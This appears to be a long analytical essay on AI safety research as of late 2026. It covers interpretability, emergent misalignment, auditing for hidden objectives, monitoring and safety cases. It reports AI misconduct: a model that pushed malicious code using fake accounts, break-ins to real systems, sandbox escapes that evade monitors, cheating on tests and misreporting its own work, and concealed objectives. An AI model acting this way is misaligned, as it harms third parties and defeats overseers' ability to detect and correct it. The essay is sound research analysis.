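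The theory correctly predicts the shape before anyone trains the network. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports essentially identical shapes in transformers and in three kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one step at a time, but not in untrained networks. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues also predicted how the transformer's attention would build the shape. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), the Simplex researchers predicted that a transformer would represent independent processes in separate subspaces, and confirmed it on artificial data. Networks trained on processes that were not independent still began with an approximate version of this separation.

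In all these experiments the researchers created the data, so they knew the hidden states. For ordinary text, nobody knows them. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Matthew Levinson, an independent researcher supported by Simplex, looked for similar shapes in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with about nine billion parameters. Levinson grouped the features of a sparse autoencoder and found 13 groups whose activity seemed to form a triangle or a tetrahedron. If such a shape represents a set of probabilities, a point's position in it should predict the next word better than any single feature. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one version of this check, while none of three randomly assembled groups did.

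Only one of the five also did well when Levinson used it to steer the model. Its features seemed to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person. However, the random groups often scored as well on steering as the real ones, and Levinson calls the findings preliminary. Even if other researchers confirm them, grammatical person is very different from deception. The *Simplex Progress Report* (2025) presents the theory as a way to predict what transformers will learn from a given distribution of training data, but for a large language model the hard part is identifying that distribution's hidden states.

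### What singular learning theory measures

Singular learning theory starts from the training process, and its central quantity is the learning coefficient λ, the measure of complexity that made simple solutions more probable when data were scarce. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined a version for a single trained network. The idea is to ask how far one can change the weights before the loss rises by more than a small tolerance ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of all nearby settings of the weights that stay within the tolerance. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks too, and if one ignores a logarithmic factor,

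V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

where c is a constant. Take a network with only two weights, u and v, whose loss rises by u² + v² as they move away from their trained values. The settings within the tolerance fill a circle of area πε, so λ is 1. Now suppose the loss rises by (u + v)² instead. If u increases and v decreases by the same amount, the loss does not change at all. The good settings fill a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is only ½. A tolerance 100 times smaller leaves a hundredth of the area in the first case and a tenth in the second. The second network is simpler in effect, because the data fix only one combination of its weights.

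Jesse Hoogland, whose organisation Timaeus develops the theory, gives the example of a neuron that never activates. Its outgoing weights can take any value without affecting the result, which lowers λ. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) explains that this connects the geometry of the loss to the algorithm a network has learned, and compares λ to the length of a program.

Nobody can compute a volume in millions of dimensions directly, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. They draw many settings of the weights close to the trained ones, with a preference for low loss, and calculate

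λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained weights)

Here n is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The estimate is small if other settings with low loss are easy to find.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues tracked this estimate while training a language model with about three million parameters. They used flat spots in the curve to divide training into five stages, then checked what the model had learned in each. It first learned which words tend to follow which, then common longer phrases. In the third and fourth stages, it formed the parts of the induction heads that let it copy earlier text. Training runs from other random starting points had similar stages, as did a much smaller model trained on regression problems. The published version,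 *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, drops "drives" from the title, and its abstract describes the link as "suggestive evidence".

The measurement would be useful for safety only if it could reveal a mechanism in a large model that researchers had not already analyzed. Ji, Wang and Sun made the first test of this kind in November, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026). They used Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters and 154 saved copies from different points in its training. The task was to close nested brackets in the right order, which the finished model did about 60% of the time. They used interventions alone to identify the components that carry out the task, and separately measured the local geometry of all 144 components in every saved copy.

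From one copy of the model to the next, changes in a component's geometry correlated with changes in its causal importance, with a median rank correlation of 0.51 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so measuring geometry could help detect that the model was changing but was much less useful for finding the component responsible. The 0.51 figure comes from a simple measure of curvature. A count closer to the learning coefficient was more specific to each component, but it did not track the growth of a component that had already joined the bracket circuit.

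Ji and colleagues also found that, at this scale, the usual sampling method moves each weight by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions. When they restricted the samples enough to prevent this, the result reflected only the assumptions they had put in. Estimates of λ for other large models may have the same flaw.

Related methods have transferred better. They measure susceptibility, or how strongly part of a network responds to a slight change in the data. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used susceptibilities to find 510 interpretable clusters of patterns in a model with 14 million parameters. About half matched features from a sparse autoencoder, and the clusters remained coherent in models up to 100 times larger. *Patterning* (2026) describes the reverse, choosing data to produce a desired structure. It made a known circuit in a small language model form earlier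 or later by giving some training examples more weight.

Hoogland hopes that developers will eventually start with a list of the values and abilities they want and work out the training data from it. He acknowledges that, even for idealised Bayesian learners, the theory's established result about generalisation covers only new data of the same kind as the training data. For slightly different data, susceptibilities give a first correction, like the first term of a Taylor series. For very different data, he suggests that a few more terms may be enough, as they often are in physics. This is least likely to work for deception, the failure people fear most. A Taylor series is accurate close to its starting point, but a deceptive model would behave well in familiar conditions and then change abruptly when it had a chance to take control.

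### Emergent misalignment

The finding with the most direct bearing on safety is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes broad misbehaviour. In a 2025 behavioural experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not disclose them to the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for the eradication of humanity. When the researchers kept the same code but had the user request it for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The code alone therefore did not cause the misbehaviour, which apparently depended on what the code implied about the assistant's intentions.

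Other researchers soon produced the effect in many kinds of model and with other training data, such as bad medical advice. Because they used different data, training settings and test questions, it was hard to tell how general the effect was. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) published the most systematic comparison, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, in November. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour on 3,202 prompts, leaving out any prompt from the same field as the training data. Control models trained on good answers to the same questions showed almost no change.

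Their score is the share of the possible increase that actually occurred. If a model misbehaved on 10% of prompts before the fine-tuning and on 55% afterwards, it covered half of the remaining 90 points and scores 0.5. Averaged over the datasets, the results were:

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
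| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

A prediction based only on the GPT-4o experiment, that narrow training could cause broad misbehaviour in a new model, would have been right for seven of these eight models, though only barely for Gemma-4-31B. The strength of the effect could not have been predicted from that experiment, and it did not track model size. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect general damage, since the fine-tuning also lowered its scores on ordinary tests by almost seven percentage points. The original method, training on insecure code, also transferred poorly. After this training, the eight models gave misaligned answers to Betley's own questions about 0% of the time on average, although some other kinds of misbehaviour increased.

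Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues suggest that its hybrid design may be the reason, because their fine-tuning method, which trains small additions to a model and leaves the original weights alone, reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of Qwen's 64 layers. If they are right, Qwen may be as vulnerable as the other models to a different fine-tuning method. They did only one training run for each combination of model and dataset, which is too few to settle the question.

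A good explanation of the mechanism would let researchers predict such differences. In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to trace the effect to features that represent personas, or types of character. They propose that a language model learns from its training text to imitate many sorts of people, including malicious ones, and that training on bad answers strengthens a malicious persona the model already had. Barez and colleagues report that such features have sometimes revealed misalignment before behavioural tests did.

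*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the strongest causal evidence for this account, from one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers found a small set of directions that four unrelated kinds of bad data had in common and that existed before any fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but removing them from the weight updates instead reduced it only to 26.6%. Adding the directions to the original model, which had seen no bad data, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

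There is also some evidence that emergent misalignment can be predicted. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's activations on the test questions, recorded before fine-tuning, could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. A developer could use this as an early warning. However, the researchers already had that model's activations, and nobody has yet used the persona account to predict which new models will be vulnerable. Domingues and colleagues point out that the rival explanations, which emphasise the implied intent or the training process, rest on different models and data, so nobody can yet test them against one another.

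### A blind audit of one model

Interpretability tools may be general even where the findings are not. Anthropic tested this in the exercise Amodei mentioned, which had a "red team" and several "blue teams". Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues describe it in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025).

The researchers first trained a model on invented documents about the flaws of reward models, the automated systems that score answers during training. According to one document, reward models give recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others that they had never rewarded, which suggests that it had acquired the general aim of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it not to reveal this aim.

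Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. Three had access to the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the hidden objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, tried to provoke the model into revealing the objective, and searched the training documents. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read the replies, and did not find the objective.

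This is good evidence that access to a model's internals and training history helps an auditor, but weaker evidence for interpretability. The successful teams had both the training data and the weights, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed, and the data included documents about the flaws that the model exploited. An outside auditor might have neither the data nor the weights. The experiment was also small, with four teams and one model, and the researchers had planted the objective themselves.

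A similar limit applies to "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to misbehave when a particular trigger appears. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which other researchers used probes on the models' activations to detect this hidden behaviour, which ordinary tests had missed. Nobody knows how well the same probes would detect deception that arose without anyone intending it. More recent evidence is mixed. AI agents that audited other models using current tools for reading activations did not clearly do better than agents that relied on behaviour alone.

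### The trouble with sparse autoencoders

The audit was among the better results for sparse autoencoders. In the same year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and others on Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tested whether these tools help detect harmful intent in users' requests. They focused on requests unlike those used to build the detector, because a detector that works only on familiar requests is of little use. Detectors built on sparse autoencoders did worse than plain linear probes, which also need much less compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

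In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) came to a similar view. In some of their experiments, sparse autoencoders looked promising at first, for example in finding misleading correlations or poor-quality data, but simple methods then did about as well. The researchers did not rule out that sparse autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

One reason may be that the features are often the wrong ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from a known set of features and checked whether sparse autoencoders could find those features. Three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of them, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. This can happen because different sets of features can add up to nearly the same activations, just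 as a £12 bill could be made up of £10 and £2 or £7 and £5.

These results do not contradict the audit. A probe needs labelled examples, so it suits a danger that people can already describe. The auditing teams did not know what they were looking for, and a long list of imperfect features can still contain a useful clue. But such a list is poor evidence that something is absent. If a tool misses nine out of ten features in a case where researchers know the answer, its failure to find a deception feature in a real model is very little reassurance.

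### Nanda's change of view and Segerie's critique

Nanda turned away from complete reverse-engineering in mid-2024, according to *Neel Nanda*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. He no longer sees a realistic way to understand models well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. He also said that developers need a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. He wants researchers to do "model biology" as well, in which they would examine a model that does something alarming to find out whether there is reason for concern.

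This is a move towards system-by-system safety. A probe for harmful intent is part of one product's defences, and model biology studies behaviour that somebody has already noticed in a particular model. Nanda's experience is strong evidence about sparse autoencoders and the pace of the research, since he had good reason to want the ambitious version to succeed. It is weaker evidence about general understanding, because the theories of Simplex and Timaeus do not depend on a complete list of a network's features.

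Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French safety researcher, made a broader attack in 2023 in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He rejected most of the ways in which interpretability was supposed to reduce the risk from AI. He argued that it is a poor guide to future systems, that it cannot detect deception, and that even solving it completely would leave the dangers of misuse and of failed coordination between developers. He also worried that it could speed up the development of more capable AI, and that too many young researchers were choosing it over more useful work.

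Later evidence counts against part of Segerie's argument. Since he wrote, Simplex has predicted the internal structure of networks before training them, and researchers have found planted deception by looking inside models. But he was asking about powerful future systems and deception that nobody planted, and there is still no success on either. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with improvements to state space models, which show that the field has practical value but also support his worry about more capable AI.

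Defenders of the ambitious goal can reply that researchers have been trying to understand networks that nobody designed to be understood. Some researchers now train networks with most of their connections set to zero, so that each computation involves fewer parts. Leo Gao, a leading advocate of full understanding, wants researchers to prove that they have found the right parts by showing that those parts are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. He accepts that current tools are far from meeting this standard for the largest models. It is also unclear whether companies would adopt a design that was easier to understand if it performed worse.

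### The field at the end of 2026

In their survey, Barez and colleagues examine whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They conclude that many researchers have assumed it does, but that the assumption is "largely untested". The field has no agreed standard for judging an explanation, and different methods use measures that can't be compared. It has also split into six schools. Two are Nanda's pragmatists and the defenders of complete understanding. A third studies how structures develop during training, and a fourth looks for the causes of bad behaviour in the training process so that developers can prevent it. Of the two newer schools, one trains models to explain themselves and the other uses AI to automate the analysis.

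Research that traces a model's properties to causes in its training has produced some of the more practical results. For example, developers can filter dangerous information out of the training data, and restoring it then takes much more fine-tuning. This kind of work is closest to what advocates of general understanding promise, because it aims to forecast a model's properties before training has finished.

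There are also theoretical limits to what any inspection can guarantee, because a finite set of observations can fit more than one account of a network's mechanism. This has already happened with tiny networks doing exact mathematics, which competent researchers had studied closely. In 2023 researchers explained how small networks learn group operations, a type of abstract arithmetic. A second team showed in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team found both incomplete and proposed a broader one. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors say how much of a model they examined, and never report simply that it contains no mechanism for deception.

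Model designs are also changing. Researchers developed most current methods on standard transformers, but many recent models contain smaller networks called "experts", sometimes 256 or more in one layer, and send each piece of text through only a few of them. An intervention in one layer may change which experts the later layers use, so it is hard to tell what caused the result. Other models, such as state space models, replace some of the attention mechanism with a memory that they update at each step. Researchers have adapted several tools to these designs with varying success. The computing required is another obstacle. One of the more detailed methods already takes thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips for a model with nine billion parameters, and the leading models are far larger.

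## The case for making each system safe

Interpretability researchers may need many more years to explain a large language model, and developers release new ones every few weeks. People who favour system-by-system safety conclude that effort should go first into existing models. They point out that harm comes from a particular system, such as a chatbot that helps a user make a weapon. Developers can test that system today and use what they learn from its failures to repair it and build the next one, all without a complete theory of neural networks.

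Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's version of this strategy in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They accept that other approaches might give more robust and general guarantees, but doubt that these will be ready in time, since they think developers could plausibly build very powerful AI by 2030. They therefore chose methods that developers can quickly add to current training, though they admit these methods are imperfect.

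The premise that harm comes from particular systems is nearly true by definition. An exception is what Shah and colleagues call structural risks, which they set aside. In these, many people, organisations and AI systems interact to cause harm and no single one of them is at fault, so making one system safe does not remove the risk.

The premise about feedback needs more support, because people learn from a failure only if they survive it and notice it. Shah and colleagues rely on an assumption they call approximate continuity. They expect no sudden leap in general ability while computing power and research effort grow gradually, so a flaw in their method should appear first in a system too weak to do severe harm. The assumption allows for very fast progress in calendar time, as long as each system is only somewhat more capable than the last. It also lets them limit their plan to AI that matches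 or beats 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave the new dangers of superintelligence for later. In Garrabrant's sense of robustness to scale, the plan aims to be robust only to the next few increases in capability.

### What a developer does for one model

Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse, in which a user directs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, and misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. To address misuse, the developer first tests a new model's abilities on tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, having decided beforehand what score would indicate that serious misuse is possible. If the model scores below that threshold, the developer can argue that it is unable to cause the harm and needs no special protection against misuse.

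A model above the threshold needs safeguards. The developer first trains it to refuse harmful requests, even when users try jailbreaks. Removing the dangerous ability from the trained model would be better, but Shah and colleagues report that nobody has found a reliable way to do this. To prevent misalignment, the developer rewards good behaviour, which requires someone who can recognise it. People cannot reliably judge work that is far beyond their own ability, so the plan is for AI systems to help them, which is called amplified oversight. The developer must also work out which situations to include in training so that the model behaves well in others.

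The next safeguards are meant to work even if this training has failed. The developer limits what the model can reach and monitors what it does, as a company's security staff would with an employee who might be disloyal. The developer also monitors for users with bad intentions, and may use classifiers that estimate how harmful a request is, readings of the model's activations, or people who check samples by hand. Olah's worry about training a network to look sound applies here too, so Shah and colleagues are wary of using the results of monitoring to train the model.

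Access can depend on who the user is. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos has looser ones, and organisations must apply to use it.

The developer then has a red team attack its safeguards. A real attacker may put in far more effort than a red team can, so Shah and colleagues would give the team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. They also want the team to work separately from the people who built the safeguards, who may overlook the same flaws in testing that they overlooked in design. Interpretability can help at this stage, and may have helped in the blind audit of a model with a planted objective.

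Finally, the developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. For misuse, the developer can argue either that the model is unable to do the harm or that the red team could not get past the safeguards. Shah and colleagues write that a red team can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but they concede that more research is needed to turn this measurement into an estimate of the overall risk.

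Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a safety case for particular models, arguing in eight claims that they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. One claim is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes it designed to be adversarial, the training these models had, and the tests it ran on them. Each reason alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Two of the four draw on experience beyond these models, so even a safety case for particular models depends partly on patterns that hold across models, and nobody has a theory that explains why those patterns should continue.

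### What the assessments of late 2026 found

The most informative evidence began with a failure in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026), though nobody came to harm.

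AISI and Anthropic both learned from these incidents. AISI tightened the security of its tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of the recent incidents. Later models also seem to have improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, and that newer models behaved better.

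If better training caused that improvement, it is a good example of how feedback from failures makes the next system safer. But XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested.

Feedback on failures can also be slow. After Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests, it discovered a fourth in August that dated from January, and only because staff were gathering transcripts to share with outside evaluators. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A security blogger's reading of Anthropic's August risk report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), also mentions a gap in one of the company's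 classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months.

Feedback can be useful even when nobody understands the cause of a failure. Suppose a coding agent often fails to mention obstacles to its work, such as a missing file. The developer might reduce these omissions by adding an instruction to the product, without finding out why they happen. This would be a practical form of system-by-system safety, but the fix would cover only products that include the instruction.

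The evidence on monitoring is less encouraging. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, gives the main figures. Many monitors read the reasoning a model writes as it works, so the researchers measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing any. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

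Another test used a monitor that sees only a model's actions. Researchers asked models, including a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, to try to leave a simulated sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped the least protected sandbox without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Counting refusals, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. Monitors still caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions.

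These figures are compatible with better behaviour in newer models. AISI measured how well a model can evade a monitor when asked to, not how often it misbehaves unasked. A model that rarely misbehaves may still be hard to catch when it does, so models' behaviour can improve while monitoring becomes less effective.

### Safe because it can't, or safe because it won't?

In October, the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher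 risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even so, the review poses a problem for the case for system-by-system safety. A developer could have skipped most of the procedure and still had a low-risk model, if the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe. The low risk is then poor evidence that the rest of the procedure works.

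Every new model also erodes the protection that limited capability provides. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which deals with the danger of AI that speeds up AI research, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

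Better behaviour may not make up for this. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company considered it the best-aligned model it had released and also probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true. If a new model misbehaves a tenth as often as the old one but can do 100 times as much damage when it does, the expected harm is ten times greater. A developer who reports only how often a model misbehaves therefore gives too little information to estimate the expected harm.

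### Results that go out of date

Critics of this route argue that its evidence goes out of date whenever a new model appears. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is dated three weeks after the one for Mythos 5.1, and the newer model matched or exceeded the older one on many tests. Mythos 5.2 followed seven weeks later. Nobody could assume that a newer model would behave like the one before it, so each needed its own tests.

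Tests also become less informative as models improve. The blogger at ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had become saturated, meaning that models score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. The developer then has to rely on softer evidence. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of these decisions are good, but doubts that the method will give warning of a sudden change in models' ability to assist biological attacks.

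Defenders can reply that developers can build on earlier assessments by rerunning the old tests, comparing the results, and concentrating on what has changed. AI also reduces the work people have to do. In Anthropic's search through 481 million transcripts, a simple first scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. If models improve in small steps, a developer who repeats the assessment often enough should detect problems early.

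That reply is convincing as long as testing keeps pace with development. But it accepts that the old results no longer hold, and addresses only how much work it takes to replace them. General understanding would be the better route in this respect if it let researchers predict which results carry over to a new model, but the forecasts of emergent misalignment show that it is still far from doing so.

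### Tests that a model recognises

Evaluation awareness is a more serious problem, because it can make a new result misleading as soon as it appears. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. In its own audit, Anthropic checked whether such awareness also affected the model's behaviour. An investigator with interpretability tools examined the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored the findings. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that the judge linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how the awareness changed those choices, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

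A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests how large the effect might be. It used a task designed to tempt models to cheat. In half of the comparison, the prompt began by identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| | Took a shortcut, ordinary prompt | Took a shortcut, told of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
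| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

A developer whose test resembled the right-hand column would conclude that the new model cheats about 87% less than the old one, but the left-hand column shows a reduction of only 40%. Evaluation awareness can therefore exaggerate progress from one model to the next, which makes the better behaviour of models newer than Mythos 5 hard to interpret. peralice calls the result very tentative, since it came from one task and a couple of days' work. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with a flaw in its scoring, and sometimes misdescribed its own solutions, so its good record on obvious traps did not extend to subtler ones.

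Researchers have several ways to limit the problem. They can steer a model's activations to weaken its awareness that it is being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet, but steering may change more than that awareness. They can also monitor models during real work, as Anthropic does when its staff use its models, but ordinary work seldom gives a model the chance to do something catastrophic.

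In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise from the AISI incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often decided, for bad reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. So a model may also do real harm because it mistakes the real world for a test. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that the attack would hurt real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in other companies' models.

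They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think the scenario is not real. Testing one system is still a useful way to find faults, but it has become a weaker way to show that there are none, because a model that does well may only have recognised the test.

### The same model in different settings

In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating safety as something a developer can build into a model. Suppose a user asks a model for a persuasive email to a company's customers. The email might be ordinary marketing or part of a fraud, and the difference may lie in a link that the user adds afterwards. Because the request alone doesn't reveal the purpose, refusing it would fail honest users, while complying would sometimes help criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor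 conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email filters.

Fable and Mythos illustrate the point, since the same weights can be suitable for the public with some safeguards and only for vetted organisations with others. The four break-ins that Anthropic investigated also illustrate it. The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration left it connected to the internet, so an action that would have been part of the exercise in a closed network was an attack on a stranger's computer.

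The model may still have been partly at fault. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints are listed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), notes that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later backed away from the letter. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. In a badly configured setting, a model that stops to check whether its target is real is safer than one that does not.

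The objection is strong against work on the model alone, but system-by-system safety includes the filters, permissions and monitors around it. AISI now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, which is also the idea behind DeepMind's second line of defence. Knowledge of neural networks would not solve the email problem either, because the missing fact is about the user's plans, which the weights don't contain. The objection does show that one safety case cannot cover every use of a model. A developer that connects the model to new tools, or removes a filter for a trusted customer, has made a different system and needs a new argument that it is safe.

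### When safeguards fail together

Engineers call the layering of safeguards defence in depth. How much protection it gives depends on whether the layers fail together. Suppose three layers each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the failures are fully correlated, so that anything that gets past one layer gets past them all, all three fail together 10% of the time, and the second and third layers add no protection.

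Most real cases lie in between. Let c be the chance of some shared cause that defeats every layer, and let p be the chance that a layer fails when the shared cause is absent. The chance that all three fail is then

c + (1 − c)p³

If c is 2% and each layer still fails 10% of the time overall, p is about 8.2% and the formula gives about 2.05%. A cause that arises one time in 50 therefore makes a joint failure about 20 times as likely as it would be with independent layers. A developer who tested the layers one at a time would measure a 10% failure rate for each and would not detect this increase.

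In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) looked for such shared causes among seven alignment techniques. Two of these are reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, and a variant in which an AI system gives the feedback according to written rules. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds concepts such as honesty in a model's activations and strengthens or weakens them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the result.

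For each technique, Dung and Mai asked whether it would be likely to fail under seven conditions. It might cost more than developers will pay, or break down when AI becomes extremely capable or improves in a sudden jump. Models might become deceptive early in training, or AI systems might collude. Narrow training might cause emergent misalignment. Judging a piece of work might turn out to be about as hard as doing it. Finally, what a model learned in alignment training might generalise badly to new situations. In their table, "yes" would mean that the condition threatens the technique:

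| Technique | Cost | Capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
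| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The three cheapest training methods, in the top three rows, share five threats, so a developer who uses all three gains much less protection than the number of layers suggests. Debate and representation engineering are a better pair because together they leave only bad generalisation uncovered, though there is some doubt about the cost of debate. Bad generalisation threatens six of the seven techniques. Underspecification is a reason to expect this problem, since a model can pass every test in training for the wrong reason.

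Dung and Mai reached these verdicts by reasoning, without experiments, and call their analysis exploratory. A "yes" in their table can mean a remote danger or a likely one, so the table doesn't give probabilities. They list iterated amplification as free of deception and collusion in the table but warn of both in their discussion. They also left out monitoring and safety tests, which they consider promising additional layers because these work so differently from training.

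Evidence from late 2026 weakens that last hope. Monitors that read a model's reasoning and monitors that watch its actions have both become less effective as models have grown more capable, which suggests that these two layers may not fail independently. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that some of the properties monitors depend on were weakening faster than they had expected. Evaluation awareness could also cause several layers to fail together, by spoiling a developer's own tests, the red team's results and an outside evaluator's checks. It could also undermine two of Anthropic's four reasons for thinking hidden misalignment very unlikely, because the company judged its earlier models by similar tests.

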